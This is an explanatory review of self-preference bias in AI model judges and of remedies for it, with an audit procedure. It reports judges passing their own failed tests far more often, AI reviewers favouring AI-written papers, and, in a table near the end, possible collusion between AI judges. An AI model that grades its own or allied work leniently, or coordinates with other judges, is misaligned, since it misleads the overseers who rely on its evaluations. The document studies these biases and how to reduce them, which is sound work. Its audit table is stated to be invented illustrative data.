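The AI-written papers scored 6.21 on average and the human-written ones 5.94. In comparisons between papers on the same topic, the AI-written paper won 66% of the time and the human-written paper 26%, and the rest were ties. The average scores differed by less than 0.3 points, but many papers were close to the acceptance threshold, so the system accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

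People did not share this preference in a small check. Annotators compared the papers in the 15 pairs where the AI-written paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%, though a few different choices would have evened the result. These were also the pairs where the reviewing system was most likely to have overrated the AI-written paper, so the check does not show how often people would disagree with it across all 100 pairs.

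Reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also favoured the AI-written papers, although DeepSeek models had written them. This suggests a preference for AI text rather than for the reviewer's own model. In another test that supports this, a model reworded parts of human-written papers while keeping their content, and scores rose with the amount of rewording. With 40% of the text reworded, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the threshold.

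Reviewers may also penalise papers that discuss certain subjects. Human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more words about bias, risk or limitations, but AI-written papers did not, perhaps because they discussed such problems in a more positive tone. This evidence is correlational, so other differences between the papers may explain the pattern.

AI reviewers can also be lenient without favouring AI text. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers submitted before the release of ChatGPT. It inflated the ratings of papers that human reviewers had rated poorly, but its ratings of better papers were closer to the human ones. This narrows the gap in ratings between weak and strong papers, so a slight preference for a writing style can decide more outcomes.

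## What reduces self-preference, and what remains?

Evaluators can reduce self-preference with little effort by using unrelated judges, hiding the author's identity and running tests where they exist. Only the tests also catch mistakes that the judge and the author share. Some of the more technical remedies reverse good verdicts along with bad ones.

### Choosing an unrelated judge

The simplest remedy is to stop models from judging their own work, but a replacement judge from the same family may not help much. Pombal and colleagues report that, on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed if the code was its own. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same company, was about 9 times as likely to do this for GPT-5's code as for code from unrelated models. Both figures are partly due to GPT-5's faults being hard to spot. Even so, a developer who replaced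 GPT-5 with GPT-oss-120B would have kept much of the problem.

Using different judges for different models creates another problem, because one judge may be stricter than another. Suppose GPT-5 and Claude each deserve 70 points out of 100 and grade each other. If Claude grades everyone 5 points too low and GPT-5 grades accurately, GPT-5 scores 65 and Claude scores 70, although neither judged itself. It is safer to have one unrelated judge grade all the candidates, or to use the same outside judges for both models in each comparison.

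Excluding related models from judging can also exclude the best judge, such as GPT-5, which was the best judge on code. Developers do not always disclose whose text they trained a model on, so an evaluator may not know which models are related.

### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed using a jury of several models instead of a single judge. According to Pombal and colleagues' summary of the evidence, such juries are more accurate and less prone to self-preference than individual judges.

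Pombal and colleagues tested a committee of five judges from different model families, which decided each criterion by majority vote. Members still voted on their own answers, but needed two others to agree for their verdict to stand. The table gives the leniency ratio for each member's answers, where 1 means they are treated the same as answers from unrelated models.

| Member | IFEval, judging alone | IFEval, committee | LiveCodeBench, judging alone | LiveCodeBench, committee |
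|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On code, the ratio fell significantly for every member except Qwen. On IFEval, most ratios fell, but no single change was statistically significant. The committee was at least as accurate on IFEval as each of its members.

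The committee passed Gemma's failed tests only 0.41 times as often as those of unrelated models, probably because Gemma's faults were easier to catch, so the ratio does not show that the committee was fair to Gemma. The remaining ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5 may also reflect how hard its faults were to catch, rather than self-preference. GPT-5 has only one vote, so at least two other judges must also have passed each of its failed tests that the committee passed.

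Shared errors explain some of this. Pombal and colleagues looked at the tests that every model's code had failed, where the right verdict is always "failed". Judges with unrelated errors would agree on these tests only as often as chance predicts. The five judges agreed more often, with a coefficient of 0.15 on code and 0.31 on IFEval (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Correlated errors limit how much extra judges can help, and five judges cost about five times as much as one.

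Pombal and colleagues conclude that including good judges matters more than mixing model families, but their analysis does not test this directly. They took all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges and looked for what predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, without using the committees' own verdicts. Higher accuracy among members was also associated with more self-preference, as GPT-5's results on code illustrate. Accurate judges are still a sensible choice for a panel, because a majority of poor judges will often be wrong. Testing whether they reduce bias would require calculating the ratio from each committee's majority votes.

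A panel can also show which criteria to distrust. On IFEval, average self-preference fell when Pombal and colleagues removed the criteria on which judges often disagreed. This filter needs no answer key. However, judges may disagree most about difficult work, so the filter could remove the criteria that best separate strong models. It also keeps any criterion on which all the judges make the same mistake. Rewriting the disputed criteria, or having people grade responses on them, would lose less information.

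### Changing what the judge has to decide

Where a program can check the work, the evaluator can use the program instead of a model judge, which removes the judge's bias for everything the program covers. Asking a model to apply objective criteria is not enough, since judges still favoured their own work on IFEval and LiveCodeBench, where every criterion was objective.

For other tasks, rubrics and direct scores produce less self-preference than pairwise comparison. Judges showed slightly less self-preference when they saw all the rubric's criteria at once, which also takes fewer queries than asking about each one separately. They were slightly more lenient towards themselves on negative criteria, such as "is overly verbose", where meeting the criterion lowers the score. Rubric authors could try stating such criteria positively, although Pombal and colleagues did not test this.

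Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, kept pairwise comparison but split the decision into five. The judge chooses the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on at least three of these wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style can sway one general impression more easily than five specific comparisons.

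To measure the effect, they had 20 models answer 100 general requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not compete, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers to the same request counted as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged such pairs in both orders, and the team calculated

bias = share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times − share in which it picks a given outside answer over another both times.

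The second term corrects for order bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero on both terms. It seems unlikely to remove general preferences for a style as well, though Yang and colleagues say it does. Each outside answer can be either the given answer or its rival, so a preference for long answers raises the second term in some pairs and lowers it in others. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will still appear to favour itself.

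The bias ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three had a bias close to zero.

The structured method reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in the four most biased models, on which it was tested. LongCat's bias fell most, by 69.9% to about 0.09. If 31.5% is the average of the four reductions, the other three averaged only about 19%. A 19% reduction would lower DeepSeek-V3.2's bias from 0.226 to about 0.18. The judges remained about as good at picking the better answer when one was clearly better.

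The method needs no training, only a longer prompt and more computation. But Yang and colleagues' published prompt asks for only a single letter, so a judge could skip the five comparisons and give its general impression. An evaluator can prevent this by having the judge print all five choices and counting them with a program. It is also unclear whether the method would help a judge like Claude, which was already too hard on its own answers.

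### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen, Wei and colleagues studied questions with checkable answers and reported that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned step by step before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this test using their baseline, which subtracts the judge's support for other models' wrong answers. Reasoning helped in some cases, but it increased self-preference in the Qwen judges and on MMLU overall. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

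Pombal and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on IFEval and found no reduction in self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, but the intervals were too wide to show a trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three set levels, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

The ratio can rise even if Claude becomes less lenient towards itself. At the default setting, Claude passed 36% of the criteria that its own outputs had failed and 37% of those that unrelated models' outputs had failed. If reasoning cut these rates to 16% and 10%, the ratio would rise to 1.6, although Claude would pass fewer than half as many of its own failures. In that case, reasoning would make Claude a better but less even-handed judge.

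The benefit of reasoning probably depends on whether it can uncover the mistake. Solving the problem first, as in Zhou's experiment, helps a judge that can usually solve it. If a judge has a fact wrong, more reasoning may make it more confident in its original answer. This could explain the rise on MMLU, which relies heavily on memory.

### Hiding the author

An evaluator can easily remove model names from prompts, file headers and change records. This prevents the shifts in judgement that author labels cause, which were usually modest. A judge may still recognise the style, and rewording the work to hide it has had mixed results.

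For an agent that reviews its own code, moving the review to a new conversation may matter more, because Khullar and colleagues found that judges can be much more lenient when code appears as their own earlier reply. The new conversation should contain the task and the changes, but not the discussion that produced them. But the reviewer then no longer knows why the author made certain choices, and may report deliberate ones as faults. A summary by the author would restore some of this context, but could bring back the author's mistaken assumptions.

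### Steering the judge's internal activity

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference from inside the model. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared its own summaries of 1,000 news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. Three models from other families decided by majority vote which summary was better. The team discarded pairs in which the order of the summaries changed a judge's verdict.

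They then built steering vectors, which are patterns added to the model's internal activity while it runs. One method subtracts the model's average activity over biased verdicts from its average over unbiased ones. The other adjusts the pattern step by step to make the desired verdict more likely and the biased one less likely. They built each kind with prompts that named the author and with prompts that did not.

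For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge on examples of good and bad verdicts. The table shows how often each intervention reversed the judge's original verdict. A perfect intervention would reverse every undeserved verdict and no others.

| Intervention | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, author hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
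| Averaged vector, author shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, author hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, author shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The two averaged vectors mostly made the judge vote against itself, whether or not its summary was better. If a judge decides 100 comparisons, with 30 undeserved votes for itself, 40 deserved ones and 30 correct votes for the other summary, it is right 70 times. The optimised vector with the author hidden corrects 29 of the 30 undeserved votes but makes 34 correct votes wrong, so the judge is right about 65 times. With either averaged vector, it is right fewer than 60 times. Fine-tuning corrects only half of the undeserved votes but makes few correct votes wrong, so the judge is right about 78 times.

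Adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt did not reverse any of the judge's undeserved votes. Barzdukas and colleagues think the steering vectors are unstable because self-preference involves several directions in the model's internal activity, or a pattern too complex for a single direction. Order bias may also have blurred the signal. The study covers one small judge and one kind of task. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their commercial models.

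The vectors may not target self-preference. The baseline study, which most of the same researchers later worked on, warns that interventions can end up correcting ordinary judging errors instead. Applying a vector while the judge compares two other models' summaries would test this. If the vector reverses as many verdicts there as it does when one of the summaries is the judge's own, it does not act specifically on self-preference.

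### Which remedies work against collusion?

None of these studies tested judges that were coordinating, so the table shows what each remedy should do in principle against the three things people call collusion.

| Remedy | Correlated leniency | Tacit coordination | Deliberate coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from another family | Helps where the families' errors differ | Helps if judges favour only copies or relatives | Helps if the judge is not part of the arrangement |
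| Panel with a majority vote | Helps if most members catch the fault | Helps if most members do not take part | Helps if most members do not take part |
| Tests and verified answers | Prevent it wherever they apply | Prevent it wherever they apply | Prevent it wherever they apply |
| Structured scoring or reasoning | May help if the judge can find the fault | Little reason to expect an effect | Little reason to expect an effect |
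| Hidden names and a new conversation | No effect on shared blind spots | Helps unless the judge recognises the style | Blocks earlier messages, but not a signal in the work |
| Steering against self-preference | No clear effect | Unknown | Unknown |

### An audit that an evaluator could run

Suppose a developer wants to rank models A, B, C and D, each from a different company, using the same four models as judges. Each model answers 500 questions similar to those it will face in use. The developer removes all names and has each judge compare every pair of answers in both orders, always in a new conversation.

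This takes 24,000 verdicts. In general, k models and q questions require

k²(k − 1) × q

verdicts, so eight models would need 224,000. Direct scoring needs only k² × q, or 8,000 for four models.

The developer should also check that each judge can tell good answers from bad ones. Yang and colleagues did this with pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. GLM-4.5-Air picked the better answer in only 52% of these pairs, so its apparent self-preference of 0.095 means little.

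The table gives invented results, as the share of comparisons that each judge awards to each model.

| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers | D's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| B | 58% | 56% | 47% | 39% |
| C | 59% | 49% | 55% | 37% |
| D | 57% | 51% | 48% | 44% |

The developer reads down each column to compare judges on the same answers. Judge A gives its own answers 66%, 8 points more than the other three judges' average of 58%. Judge D ranks its own answers last, but still gives them 6 points more than the other judges do.

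To check whether A is wrong about its own answers, which these figures can't show, the developer takes 100 comparisons that A should lose according to tests, an answer key or human judges. Suppose A votes for its own answer in 40 of them, while the other models vote for A's answer in 25 on average. The extra 15 votes are specific to A, and the other 25 reflect errors that the other models make too.

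A shared mistake could still explain the 15 points. C will have given the same wrong answer as A on some of these questions. If C votes for A's answer about 40% of the time on those questions, the mistaken belief is enough to explain A's votes, regardless of who wrote the answer.

The margin of error on the 15 points is roughly 11 points either way with 100 comparisons and about 5 with 400. Human checks at this scale are affordable. Yang and colleagues assume three annotators per answer, two to three minutes each and $25 an hour, which comes to $2.50 to $3.75 per answer. Checking both answers in 400 comparisons would cost $2,000 to $3,000. The real cost would be higher, because people would also have to read comparisons that A deserves to win.

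For the final ranking, the developer can count only verdicts from judges that wrote neither answer, so C and D decide between A and B. This requires no new verdicts. To look for coordination, the developer can repeat part of the audit with false author names and different information about who will review whom. The developer also needs to repeat the audit whenever a company updates one of the judges, because that judge's behaviour may change.

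The checked sample is essential even if the judges agree closely, because all four may share a bias.
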